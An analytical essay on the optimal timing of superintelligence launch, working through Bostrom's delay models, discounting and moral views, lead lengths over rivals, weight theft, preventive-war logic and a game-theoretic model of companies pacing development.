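The 97 per cent figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success gave people only 20 extra years, for a total of 60, the break-even risk would be 33 per cent. The figure also assumes that everyone gets the treatment. If one person in ten got it and the rest lived their usual 40 years, the break-even risk would be about 77 per cent. The calculation compares launching with never launching, so it doesn't support launching this year instead of next year. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that calling such a risk acceptable could be highly misleading. The model shows only that life expectancy would rise under its assumptions.

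His timing model deals with delay. It has the same structure as the basic rule, but includes the years people live before launch. If $m_0$ is the hazard before launch and $m_1$ the hazard after a successful one, the best risk at which to launch is

$$P^* = \frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + k}$$

Since $m_1$ is tiny, this is very close to $m/(m+k)$. With a starting risk of 50 per cent that falls by 10 per cent a year, the basic rule gives a wait of 9.1 years and Bostrom's model gives 9.4.

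Bostrom then adds features one at a time. The table shows the best waiting times he finds for a starting risk of 50 per cent. Each column keeps the changes from the columns to its left.

| Yearly fall in risk | Timing model | With 3% discounting | With life twice as good after launch | With risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Never launch | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | 29.1 years | Launch now | 4.4 years |
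| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.6 years |

Discounting gives a year of life less weight the further off it is. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, the centuries people stand to gain shrink in value much more than the decades they could lose, so the best wait gets longer. The effect can reverse if life after launch is far better than life now, because an impatient person also wants the better life to start sooner.

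A better life after launch shortens the wait, but only up to a point, because safety work improves people's chance of reaching that life. A 3 per cent discount rate is added to $m$ in the basic rule, raising it to 0.055. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, even an infinitely valuable future would justify launching only once the risk is below about 34 per cent. Starting from 50 per cent, that takes about three and a half years. So a developer can't justify skipping useful safety work just by pointing to how much good the system would do.

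Risk aversion in the last column means that each extra year adds less value the longer a life already is. Few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die immediately. Bostrom takes the strength of this effect from health economics research on how people value the length of their own lives. It makes the waits a little longer, but the risks at launch remain very high. When the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, launching at the best moment in this model still carries a 20.6 per cent chance of killing everyone. Aversion to one's own early death may be a poor guide to how people feel about a one-in-five chance that everyone dies together. Bostrom notes that in a related model by the economist Charles Jones, the best length of time to run a risky AI depends heavily on how fast extra benefits lose their value.

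When the risk is falling by half or more each year, the models give waits that differ by no more than a year, so a developer hardly needs to settle its views on discounting. The waits range from zero to 29 years for the same starting point when the risk is falling by 1 per cent a year. Nobody has measured how quickly safety research is reducing the risk, so a developer can't tell which of these situations it is in.

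The right wait also differs from person to person. With a starting risk of 50 per cent and $k$ at 0.2, the basic rule gives a wait of about two years for someone with ten years left to live and over nine years for someone with sixty. Bostrom argues that a policy which gives extra weight to the worst off should therefore launch earlier, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait. On an opposing view, a person who reaches about seventy has had a full life and gains little from more, so the young have the stronger claim and the wait should be longer. Bostrom rejects this view because old age now usually brings illness and loss, which he expects successful AI to remove. He adds that many old people want more time even now. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for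 excellent health.

### Building quickly and pausing late

In the models so far, the risk falls at a constant rate. In Bostrom's multiphase model, the rate depends on whether the dangerous system exists yet. He expects a burst of progress once researchers have the real system to study and use, and expects that progress to slow as they solve the easier problems.

In one set of scenarios, the system is available from the start. The risk falls at 70 per cent a year for about four months, then at 25 per cent for one year, at either 5 or 10 per cent for the next five years, and at 2 per cent after that. The table gives the best pause in each case. The risk at launch is calculated from these rates.

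| Starting risk | Best pause if the later rate is 5% | Risk at that launch | Best pause if the later rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 1% | None |
| 5% | 3.6 months | 3.5% | 3.6 months |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 10% | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 26% | 4.1 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 32% | 6.3 years |

Most of these pauses end exactly when safety progress slows down, because slower progress raises the level of risk at which a developer should launch. Under the basic rule with discounting, that level jumps from about 16 per cent when the risk is falling by 25 per cent a year to about 52 per cent when it is falling by 5 per cent a year. A developer whose system carries a 26 per cent risk should therefore launch as soon as progress slows this much, even though the system is no safer than it was the day before. The levels in Bostrom's full model are somewhat lower but jump in the same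 way.

The short pause therefore depends on the rates Bostrom assumed. If the later rate is 10 per cent instead of 5, the best pause from a starting risk of 50 per cent triples to about four years. He has plausible reasons for expecting an early burst of progress, but he does not derive the rates from evidence about alignment research.

He also lets the decision-maker speed up the work that comes before the system exists. In one scenario, that work would normally take five years, with the risk falling by 10 per cent a year. If the starting risk is 20 per cent, the best plan is to build the system immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. At 50 per cent, the pause lengthens to about four years. Time spent with the finished system reduces the risk faster than time spent preparing for it, so the best plan leaves as much of the waiting as possible until the system is built. At a starting risk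 of 80 per cent, however, there is no longer any reason to speed up the earlier work.

Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that a developer should move quickly towards AGI, then be ready to slow down before putting it to full use. He adds that the models alone do not support any particular policy, partly because a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

The weakest part of this advice is the assumption that a finished system does no harm until its launch, which ignores internal deployment and theft. If the hazard of theft is 1 per cent a month and, pessimistically, any theft leads to catastrophe, adding this to the background hazard cuts the 7.5-year wait in the first table to about ten months. The risk of theft also weakens the case for building the system quickly, because it begins only when there is something to steal. A developer that can't store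 a dangerous model safely should do more of its waiting before it trains one.

Speeding up also has no side effects in the model. If Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right that hurried developers take less care, the system would start out more dangerous than after a slower build. Bostrom's advice therefore best suits a developer that can build quickly and carefully and keep the system secure. Amodei, by contrast, thinks researchers can learn enough from today's models to justify slowing down now.

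Better medicine would also favour a longer pause. If the yearly risk of death fell to that of a healthy 20-year-old before launch, each person would lose much less by waiting. With a starting risk of 50 per cent and a later rate of 5 per cent, the best pause would rise from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 with discounting at 1.5 per cent. A commenter objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is without superintelligence. Bostrom replied that progress has been slow so far, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He sees this as another reason to pause as late as possible.

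### Whose lives count

Bostrom calculates all his figures from a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal view also counts people who might be born later. The difference matters a great deal here because if everyone alive today dies of old age while safety work continues, their descendants can still launch the system, but a launch that causes human extinction leaves no descendants.

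On the impersonal view, the hazard that matters is close to Binder's, since individual deaths no longer stop humanity from benefiting. This is why the wait rose from nine years to 39 in the earlier example. Bostrom acknowledges that his 2003 work showed that even very long delays could be best on this view if they lower existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. But delay also leaves humanity exposed to other dangers that a superintelligence might prevent, such as engineered pathogens. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that delay tends to lower total risk when the risk from AI is high relative to all other risks combined, and to raise total risk when the risk from AI is relatively low.

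Even a small concern for future people can justify a much longer wait. One commenter reran Bostrom's timing model on the assumption that people would give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. With a starting risk of 20 per cent that falls by 10 per cent a year, Bostrom's best wait is about eight months, which gives a life expectancy of 1,120 years. Giving up a tenth of that leaves 1,008 years and allows a wait of 11 years, which lowers the chance of extinction from about 19 per cent at eight months to about 6 per cent. The commenter calls the method crude, and it stretches the wait as far as the sacrifice allows without estimating the value of future lives. Even so, on Bostrom's own assumptions, existing people would have to give up little for a much safer launch.

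Other critics objected to the person-affecting view itself. Jan Kulveit argued that existing people want things a count of healthy years misses, such as happy lives for their children, a world they understand and a world that doesn't end. Bostrom agreed, but thought that concern for children, which favours delay, might roughly cancel out concern for ageing parents, which favours speed. He left the wish for the world not to end to a separate analysis of existential risk, which he had originally planned to include in the paper. That wish is the most likely to change the answer, so Kulveit's objection holds even for someone who counts only people now alive.

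The commenter habryka went further and compared the view to that of someone willing to kill others to avoid dying. He wrote that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have bet humanity's survival on slim chances of immortality. Bostrom answered that he was working out what one view implies, not the view he would endorse all things considered. He also argued that governments act more as if they were serving their present citizens than all possible future people. That may be true, but as habryka replied, caring less about future people is very different from not minding whether humanity dies out.

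The evidence on what people want is mixed. A commenter defending Bostrom cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the simplest terms. He also pointed to falling birth rates and slow progress on climate change. This is evidence that most people give priority to people alive today, but it hardly shows that they would accept a 20 per cent risk of extinction for the chance of a longer life.

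Bostrom lets $P$ stand for the expected share of humanity that dies, so a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies counts the same as the certain death of 97 per cent of people. A critic objected that almost everyone would find the second bargain horrifying, and that the first is worse because it probably leaves nobody to rebuild. Bostrom replied that deliberately killing a random group might be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not, even if the expected deaths are equal. That distinction is fair, but it doesn't explain why a policy should treat extinction as no worse than the same expected number of deaths that leave survivors.

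Counting future generations still doesn't settle whether to delay. A utilitarian wants as much well-being as possible and has no reason to care whether it belongs to humans. AI systems that replaced humanity might be conscious and might build a flourishing civilisation of their own. In that case the people alive at the time would suffer a disaster, but much of the long-term value could survive. The usual case for delay leaves out this possibility by treating an AI takeover like an asteroid strike that ends all future value. A utilitarian who favours delay has to argue that an AI civilisation would be worth less than a human one, perhaps because the systems would feel nothing or would pursue worthless goals.

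This argument is sound as a point about utilitarianism, but it removes the case for waiting only if an AI civilisation would be worth nearly as much as a successful human future. Suppose it would be worth a fraction $v$ as much. The best risk at which to launch is then $m/((1-v)(m+k))$. In the example with a 39-year wait, a $v$ of one half would shorten the wait to about 32 years, and nine-tenths would shorten it to about 16. An immediate launch would be best only if $v$ reached about 98 per cent. Nobody knows what $v$ is, and it would be negative if a failed launch left people or AI systems in lives worse than death, which could also happen.

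### Keeping an irreversible choice open

The models above mostly assume that the decision-maker knows the risk and how fast it will fall. In reality, waiting can also show that a system is safer or more dangerous than anyone thought. This uncertainty can itself be a reason to wait, because there is value in keeping an irreversible choice open while new information arrives. This is called option value.

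Suppose a developer believes its system is equally likely to carry a 2 per cent risk or a 38 per cent risk. Launching now has an 80 per cent chance of success. A year of tests would show which risk is the true one, and a replacement system with a 10 per cent risk would take two further years to build. If the developer tests first, then launches the system if the risk is 2 per cent and replaces it if the risk is 38 per cent, the chance of living to see a success is about 90 per cent, even with a background hazard of 0.025 a year. Replacing the system without testing it would give about 86 per cent. Testing helps only because the developer acts differently depending on the result. Bostrom builds this idea into a further model with repeated safety tests.

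A developer can sometimes learn faster by acting on a small scale than by waiting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a company deciding whether to adopt AI now, run a limited pilot or wait. Full deployment earns money immediately, but it costs 2 units that the company can't recover, and the installed system captures only part of any later improvement in AI. Waiting costs nothing and lets the company see how good the technology becomes before it decides. A pilot costs 0.12 units and also lets the company see this first, while teaching it how to use AI well.

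In one example, AI's usefulness starts at 1 and will rise to an uncertain level that averages 1.8. An early deployment would capture a fifth of the improvement. The company's expected gain is −0.098 from deploying now, 0.014 from waiting and 0.117 from running the pilot. If the company only waits, deployment will be profitable once usefulness reaches 2.5. What it learns from the pilot lowers that threshold to about 1.67, which makes a profitable deployment much more likely.

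Greater uncertainty about future AI makes both waiting and the pilot more valuable, because the company can proceed if the technology turns out well and decline if it doesn't. It does not change the value of deploying immediately, which depends only on the average future level. Faster expected progress can also favour holding back. If the expected future level rises from 1.8 to 2.4, the pilot's value rises to 0.726, while deploying now is worth only 0.016. But if the installed system could capture four-fifths of later improvements, deploying now would beat the pilot in the original example, with a gain of 0.358. Deployment is less of a commitment when the system is easy to update, so there is less reason to delay it.

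The model is about company profits, not catastrophes, and its numbers are illustrative. Tewari discloses that he works for a firm that invests in AI. The value of learning from a small, reversible step before a large, irreversible one still applies to frontier AI. The company can safely try its pilot because it can't lose more than the 0.12 units. A trial of a frontier model is comparable only if the developer can end it completely, with no stolen copy of the weights left behind and no successor already trained with the model's help.

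## Allowing for a rival that keeps advancing

A developer with a rival may run out of time to finish its safety work. How long it can wait alone depends on its lead, which is the time the rival would need, at its present speed, to reach the developer's current capability.

### How much delay a lead buys

Suppose a leader is six months ahead of a rival that advances at the leader's normal speed. If the leader stops, the rival catches up in six months. If the leader runs at half speed, the rival catches up in twelve months, during which the leader does six months' work. In both cases, the six-month lead allows the leader to delay its own work by six months before the rival catches up.

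A change in the rival's speed alters the total. Let $L$ be the lead, counted in months of progress at the leader's normal speed. Let $f$ be the leader's speed during the slowdown and $r$ the rival's speed, both as multiples of the leader's normal speed. The rival draws level after $L/(r-f)$ months, and the delay gained is

$$D = L\,\frac{1-f}{r-f}$$

When $r$ is 1, $f$ cancels out and only the lead matters. The table shows what happens to a six-month lead if the rival changes speed as the slowdown begins.

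| Rival's speed | Delay from stopping | Delay from running at half speed | Lead left after six months if the leader never slows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7.5 months | 10 months | 7.2 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 1.5 | 4 months | 3 months | 3 months |

Stopping works better than a long, gentle slowdown if the rival is faster than the leader. Such a rival narrows the gap even when the leader moves at full speed, so a long slowdown wastes some of the lead. If the rival is slower, the gentle slowdown works better.

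The timing of a leader's delay usually matters more than how the leader uses it. Amodei's objection to pausing in 2023 was that researchers could have learned little from the models of the time. In Bostrom's multiphase model, six months of preparation before the system exists, with the risk falling by 10 per cent a year, would reduce a 20 per cent risk to about 19 per cent. Six months with the finished system, at the faster rates he assumes for the early phases, would reduce it to about 13 per cent.

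A leader can save its lead for later only if the lead lasts. If a leader is six months ahead of a rival that is moving 1.5 times as fast, stopping now would give it four months of delay, while waiting six months before stopping would give it two. AI's growing role in research makes it fairly likely that a rival will speed up like this. METR put the recent speed-up at Anthropic at about twofold. If a rival made the same gain just as the leader stopped, a six-month lead would last three months.

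### How long current leads are

In November 2026, Anthropic gave up part of its lead by delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei (2026) announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted on the forum LessWrong in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). A complete stop of six weeks would use up nearly half of a three-month lead, but Anthropic's delay uses up less because its other research continues.

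Amodei has some reason to make leads sound short, since that makes his company's delay look more generous, but independent measurements broadly support him. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic were tied at 169 points on Epoch AI's capability index, with Google's best at 166. Epoch AI calculates that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, so Google was about two and a half months behind. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). At that rate, OpenAI went from being tied with Anthropic to being about four months behind in a day. The index covers only models that outsiders can test, so the gap between the models that companies keep to themselves could be larger or smaller.

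The most detailed estimate for China is in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*. CAISI, short for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is an American government body that tests AI models. It used nine benchmarks in April 2026 to evaluate the strongest Chinese model it had seen. The benchmarks covered hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI then placed the models on a single scale using a method from exam marking that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right answers. DeepSeek's model performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

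On the tests DeepSeek chose, the same model looked only two months behind. The difference showed up on some tests DeepSeek had not reported, including a private software test written by CAISI, on which DeepSeek's model scored 44 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI belongs to one of the governments in the race, but it committed to its list of tests in advance, so its estimate of the gap is the more believable of the two.

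Other estimates compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. These comparisons are a rough guide to China's position because Chinese developers make the strongest open-weight models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the hacking ability of frontier models since 2023, and The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports AISI's figures for how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

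| Comparison | Period | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models, general ability | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, general ability | April 2026 | About 8 months | NIST |
| Open-weight and closed models, general ability | Since January 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight and closed models, hacking | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 | AISI |
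| Open-weight and closed models, hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Mantell and Stewart |

Some of the spread comes from the method. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that developers release models every few weeks or months, so two models rarely have the same score and analysts can't simply count the days between them. They have to compare the weaker model with the next one above it, the next one below it, or a smooth line through all the scores. Epoch AI's four-month lag accompanies an average gap of 8 points, which would represent nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

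Gaps in test scores are even less useful for planning a delay. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the best Chinese models within about 3 per cent of their American rivals, the smallest gap on record. Three months earlier, British and American government testers had published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which assessed a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 for the top American models. Neither comparison shows how many months the Chinese models would need to catch up.

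An American developer could reasonably plan on a lead of about six months over Chinese developers and two or three months over American competitors. The lead over Chinese developers may be growing. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts it at up to nine months and links this to export controls and a crackdown on copying.

Even nine months is less time than Amodei or his critics want. In September Amodei hoped for an extra year or two of alignment work. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. If either of them is right, the United States cannot get enough time by using up its lead and also has to slow its rivals.

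### Copying and theft

A rival can catch up without repeating the leader's research. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers, which it can collect in bulk as a customer. This may help explain how Chinese developers have stayed within a year of the frontier with far less hardware. By Bogaart and colleagues' count, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China.

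Rivals can distill a leader's model, training their own models on its answers, only if they can query it. If the leader stops training but keeps selling its best model, rivals can keep copying it while the leader stands still. If copying lets a rival advance at 1.5 times the leader's earlier pace, a six-month lead lasts four months. Withholding the model deprives rivals of its answers. Copying can help a rival catch up, but copying alone probably won't take it far past the model it copies.

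A rival that steals the leader's weights gains the leader's capability at once, however far behind its own research was. If the risk of theft is 1 per cent a month, the chance of losing the lead this way during a six-month stop is about 6 per cent. At 5 per cent a month, it is about 26 per cent. The leader may never discover the theft, and could keep waiting because it believes it is still six months ahead.

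Blocking distillation can make stealing a model's weights more attractive. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, argues that if Chinese companies can't distil American models, American companies have even more reason to stop them from stealing the weights. Anthropic's six-week delay serves partly to protect its lead, since Amodei gives better security for the weights as one of the delay's two main purposes.

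### When the danger of being overtaken outweighs the safety gain

Suppose a leader's system carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe if launched today, and a year's work would cut that to 10 per cent. A rival that deploys first carries a risk of 30 per cent, and only the first deployment matters. If $q$ is the chance that the rival gets there during the year, waiting carries an overall risk of $0.10(1-q) + 0.30q$. This equals 20 per cent when $q$ is one half, so waiting is safer only if the chance of being overtaken is below 50 per cent. With $P_0$ for the leader's risk now, $P_1$ for its risk after the delay and $R$ for the rival's risk, the break-even chance is

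$$q^* = \frac{P_0 - P_1}{R - P_1}$$

If the rival's risk is also 20 per cent, the break-even chance of being overtaken is 100 per cent. At worst, the rival deploys a system as dangerous as the one the leader would have launched today, so waiting is never worse on safety alone. If the rival's risk is 60 per cent, the leader should wait only if its chance of being overtaken is below 20 per cent.

RogerDearnaley uses similar numbers to defend Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. He argues that if things have about an 80 per cent chance of going right when your own company moves quickly, and only 60 per cent when anyone else in the race does, stopping unilaterally is a bad bet. That is correct for an open-ended stop, during which somebody else is almost sure to deploy, but a limited delay could still make sense. If a year's work would cut the company's own risk from 20 per cent to 10, waiting is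 the better choice on these figures as long as the chance of being overtaken is below one in three.

The rival's risk is the figure a developer is most likely to get wrong, because people tend to trust their own precautions more than a competitor's. If two developers each run a 20 per cent risk but believe the other runs 40 per cent, both may turn down a delay that could only have made the world safer. Before relying on a high figure for $R$, a developer should be able to point to evidence an outsider could check, such as the rival's test results or incident record.

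The break-even chance compares waiting a full year with not waiting at all, and the best delay may lie in between. Suppose the leader's risk falls at a steady rate that halves it in a year, and that the hazard rate of being overtaken is also steady and adds up to a 50 per cent chance over the year. With the rival's risk at 30 per cent, launching today and waiting a year both carry an overall risk of 20 per cent. Waiting five months carries about 18.8 per cent. The leader should launch when its own risk has fallen to

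$$P^* = \frac{hR}{h+k}$$

where $h$ is the yearly hazard rate of being overtaken and $k$ the rate at which the leader's risk falls. In this example $P^*$ is 15 per cent. The formula resembles the basic rule for waiting without a rival, with the danger of being overtaken in place of deaths from other causes.

A steady hazard rate is a reasonable assumption when the leader has little idea where its rival stands. A leader that knew its rival was six months behind would face almost no danger of being overtaken for most of that time, and could safely wait until shortly before the lead ran out. Good information about a rival can therefore allow the leader to delay months longer.

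### When it matters who wins

In the arithmetic so far, a safe deployment by the rival is no worse than one by the leader. Amodei disagrees when the rival is a dictatorship, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Let $w$ be the harm from a rival's safe victory, as a fraction of the harm from a catastrophe. The expected harm of being overtaken is then $R + (1-R)w$ instead of $R$. The table gives the highest chance of being overtaken at which the leader should still wait a year to cut its own risk from 20 per cent to 10.

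| Harm from a rival's safe victory ($w$) | Rival's risk is 20% | Rival's risk is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 50% |
| One-tenth of a catastrophe | 56% | 37% |
| Half a catastrophe | 20% | 18% |

Even a small $w$ means that waiting can be worse than not waiting against an equally careful rival. When $w$ is one half, the rival's safety record hardly affects whether the leader should wait. The decision depends almost entirely on how bad the leader thinks the rival's victory would be.

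That depends largely on whether the winner could keep everyone else from catching up. Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve complete world domination. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first developer of AGI would necessarily gain one. If it didn't, the losers could eventually catch up, and $w$ would be much smaller.

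They also separate national self-interest from morality. A government may regard any foreign victory as a disaster for its own citizens. Someone who cares equally about people everywhere needs a reason to think that one winner would use its power much better than another. Such a reason may exist when a democracy is racing a dictatorship, but it is harder to find when the rivals are two American companies. Losing could cost a company's shareholders a fortune while making little difference to the public. A regulator judging a company's claim that it can't wait should therefore use its own estimate of $w$.

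### Why a shrinking lead creates pressure to act

Political scientists have studied a similar problem in the causes of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states fight when war destroys things they could have shared, so that there is usually a peaceful settlement both would prefer. One of his answers is that a state growing stronger can't bind itself not to demand more later. A state that expects to weaken therefore has a reason to fight now, even if the other side means well today. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell showed that the same mechanism underlies several apparently different causes of war. Bargaining fails when power shifts so far and so fast that the weakening side would lose more by waiting than the two sides together would save by not fighting.

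Suppose two states dispute a territory, and fighting would cost each of them a tenth of the territory's value. The declining state has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war today, so fighting now is worth 60 per cent of the territory to it. Next year its chance of winning will be 40 per cent. The rising state could then expect 50 per cent from a war after costs, so it would concede at most the other half, which is less than the declining state can expect from fighting now. Both would gain from a permanent deal today that gave the declining state 65 per cent, but nothing would stop the rising state from reopening the deal next year. If the declining state's chance of winning were going to fall only to 65 per cent, it could expect up to 75 per cent from a later bargain and would have no reason to fight. In this example, the declining state gains by fighting now if its chance of winning will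 fall by more than the two sides' combined costs of fighting, here 20 percentage points.

An AI leader whose lead is shrinking is in much the same position as the declining state. Deploying now may secure an advantage that will be gone in six months, and the rival can't credibly promise restraint once it is ahead. By the same logic, a leader with a secure lead should find delay easier. RogerDearnaley explains Anthropic's delay this way. He thinks American companies are less worried about China catching up because Chinese companies are finding distillation harder and the American companies' own research has sped up. This is one commenter's guess about the companies' motives, but it fits the theory.

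The same pressure can act on a rival that is behind. If the leader's delay works, its system may end up both safe and far ahead of anyone else's. A rival that expects this will think that waiting weakens its position, and may act early by deploying a system it knows is unready, stealing the leader's weights or attacking its data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race to AGI, and think it especially plausible if a state can't credibly commit to not using AGI to dominate its adversaries. Hannibal responded similarly to Fabius's delays, by trying to provoke the battle he needed. A developer that announces that delay favours it should expect its rivals to conclude that delay harms them.

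In AI, much of the downside of acting early is the danger of the deployment itself. A leader that rushes out a system with a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe bears that risk along with everyone else, and so does a rival that rushes to stop it. The higher both sides think the risk is, the larger the shift in power has to be before rushing makes sense. A leader that wants to delay safely therefore has an interest in sharing evidence of danger that its rivals won't dismiss as a trick to slow them down.

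The comparison with war is also imperfect, because a successful preventive war stops the other side's rise, while an early deployment stops a rival's only if it gives the leader lasting control. Without a decisive strategic advantage, the leader would have taken a greater risk of catastrophe and still have a rival a few months behind.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. In the four years between, the United States had a monopoly that its leaders expected to lose to a state they increasingly saw as an enemy. If a shrinking lead creates pressure to act, that pressure should have been evident in those years.

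General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in early 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic energy. But the American government never adopted preventive war as a policy. NSC 68, a secret review of strategy from April 1950, advised against it, and President Harry Truman publicly rejected it that September.

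One reason was the heavy losses a war would have brought. The United States had only 13 bombs in mid-1947 and about 50 a year later, none of them assembled, according to David Alan Rosenberg's *The Origins of Overkill* (1983). In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon concluded that even a successful atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender, or stop its army from overrunning much of Western Europe. Powell's condition for war would not have held if the expected shift in power was smaller than losses like these.

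The case therefore fits the theory, but it is a weak test. Nobody measured the costs or the shift at the time, so a supporter of the theory could have explained a war just as easily. The theory also leaves out moral objections, which NSC 68 and Truman both raised. Later events are somewhat better evidence. Marc Trachtenberg found in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) that interest in preventive action was widespread within the American government in the years after the Soviet test, when the decline of the American advantage was obvious.

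The American monopoly also gave the Soviet Union strong reason to hurry and to steal, even though the United States didn't attack. Two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin set up a special committee under Lavrentiy Beria, his security chief, to build a Soviet bomb as fast as possible. Soviet spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, supplied details of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet device closely copied its design. David Holloway estimates in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two.

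American officials also misjudged how long they had. Two leaders of the wartime research effort, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, predicted in 1944 that another capable country could catch up in three or four years, which was about right. But Groves thought it might take the Soviet Union up to twenty. In July 1949, weeks before the Soviet test, the Central Intelligence Agency gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. The United States learned of the test because its aircraft picked up radioactive debris, but a rival's unreleased AI model leaves no such trace. A developer that plans to wait until the last month of an estimated six-month lead needs a far more accurate estimate than the CIA's.

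## Judging whether rivals would hold back too

A developer can wait much longer if its rivals slow down too. In January 2026, the heads of two competing AI companies suggested they might do so, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript of their joint session in Davos. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, thought a "slightly slower pace" might be good, so that society could get the arrival of AGI right, but said it would require some coordination. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, thought AGI might be only one or two years away, but said he would prefer Hassabis's timeline of five to ten.

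The moderator told Amodei that he could just slow down. Amodei replied that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to get. He added that if the United States stopped selling them chips, the competition would be "between me and Demis", and he was very confident that the two of them could work that out.

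In a separate appearance, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing to do the same. He answered "I think so", according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). Accounts of the joint session disagree about whether Hassabis or Amodei said that more time "would be better for the world", though both had already said much the same. The World Economic Forum's machine-made transcript attributes the line to Hassabis, while Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* and Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) attribute it to Amodei.

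These statements are weak evidence of what either company would do, because a company gives nothing up by offering to slow down if everybody else does. They are more useful for describing the problem. Transformer called it a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both slowed. Hassabis's answer better fits a coordination problem, in which each side wants to slow if the other slows and to race if the other races. Companies in that position mainly need assurance about each other, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma they would need someone to enforce a slowdown.

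Economists have modeled when each situation arises. They look for an equilibrium, in which each player has a plan and none could do better by changing only its own. A game can have several equilibria, and the players can get stuck in one they all dislike.

### When pacing pays two competing companies

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two companies that care only about profit would pace without a government making them. Each company chooses a speed at every moment, from 0 for a pause to 1 for racing as fast as it can, and it can speed up again whenever it likes. Safety, which covers both alignment research and institutions, advances at a steady speed $g$ between 0 and 1, whatever the companies do. (The earlier comparison used $g$ for the growth of danger.)

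The companies face no risk until the more advanced one exceeds the level that safety has reached. Beyond that level, a disaster that permanently ends both companies' profits has a hazard rate of $\lambda$. A company's profit rises in proportion $a$ with each unit of its own capability and falls in proportion $b$ with each unit of its rival's. Since $a$ is larger than $b$, both companies earn more when they advance together. They discount future profit at rate $r$.

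Suppose the companies start level with each other and with safety. If both pace, they advance at speed $g$ without risk and their profits grow at $g(a-b)$. Each unit of current profit is then worth

$$P = \frac{1}{r - g(a-b)}$$

If both race, profits grow faster, at $a-b$, but the chance of losing everything works like extra discounting. With a constant hazard, each unit of current profit is worth

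$$R = \frac{1}{r + \lambda - (a-b)}$$

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when $P$ is at least as large as $R$, which simplifies to

$$\lambda \ge (1-g)(a-b)$$

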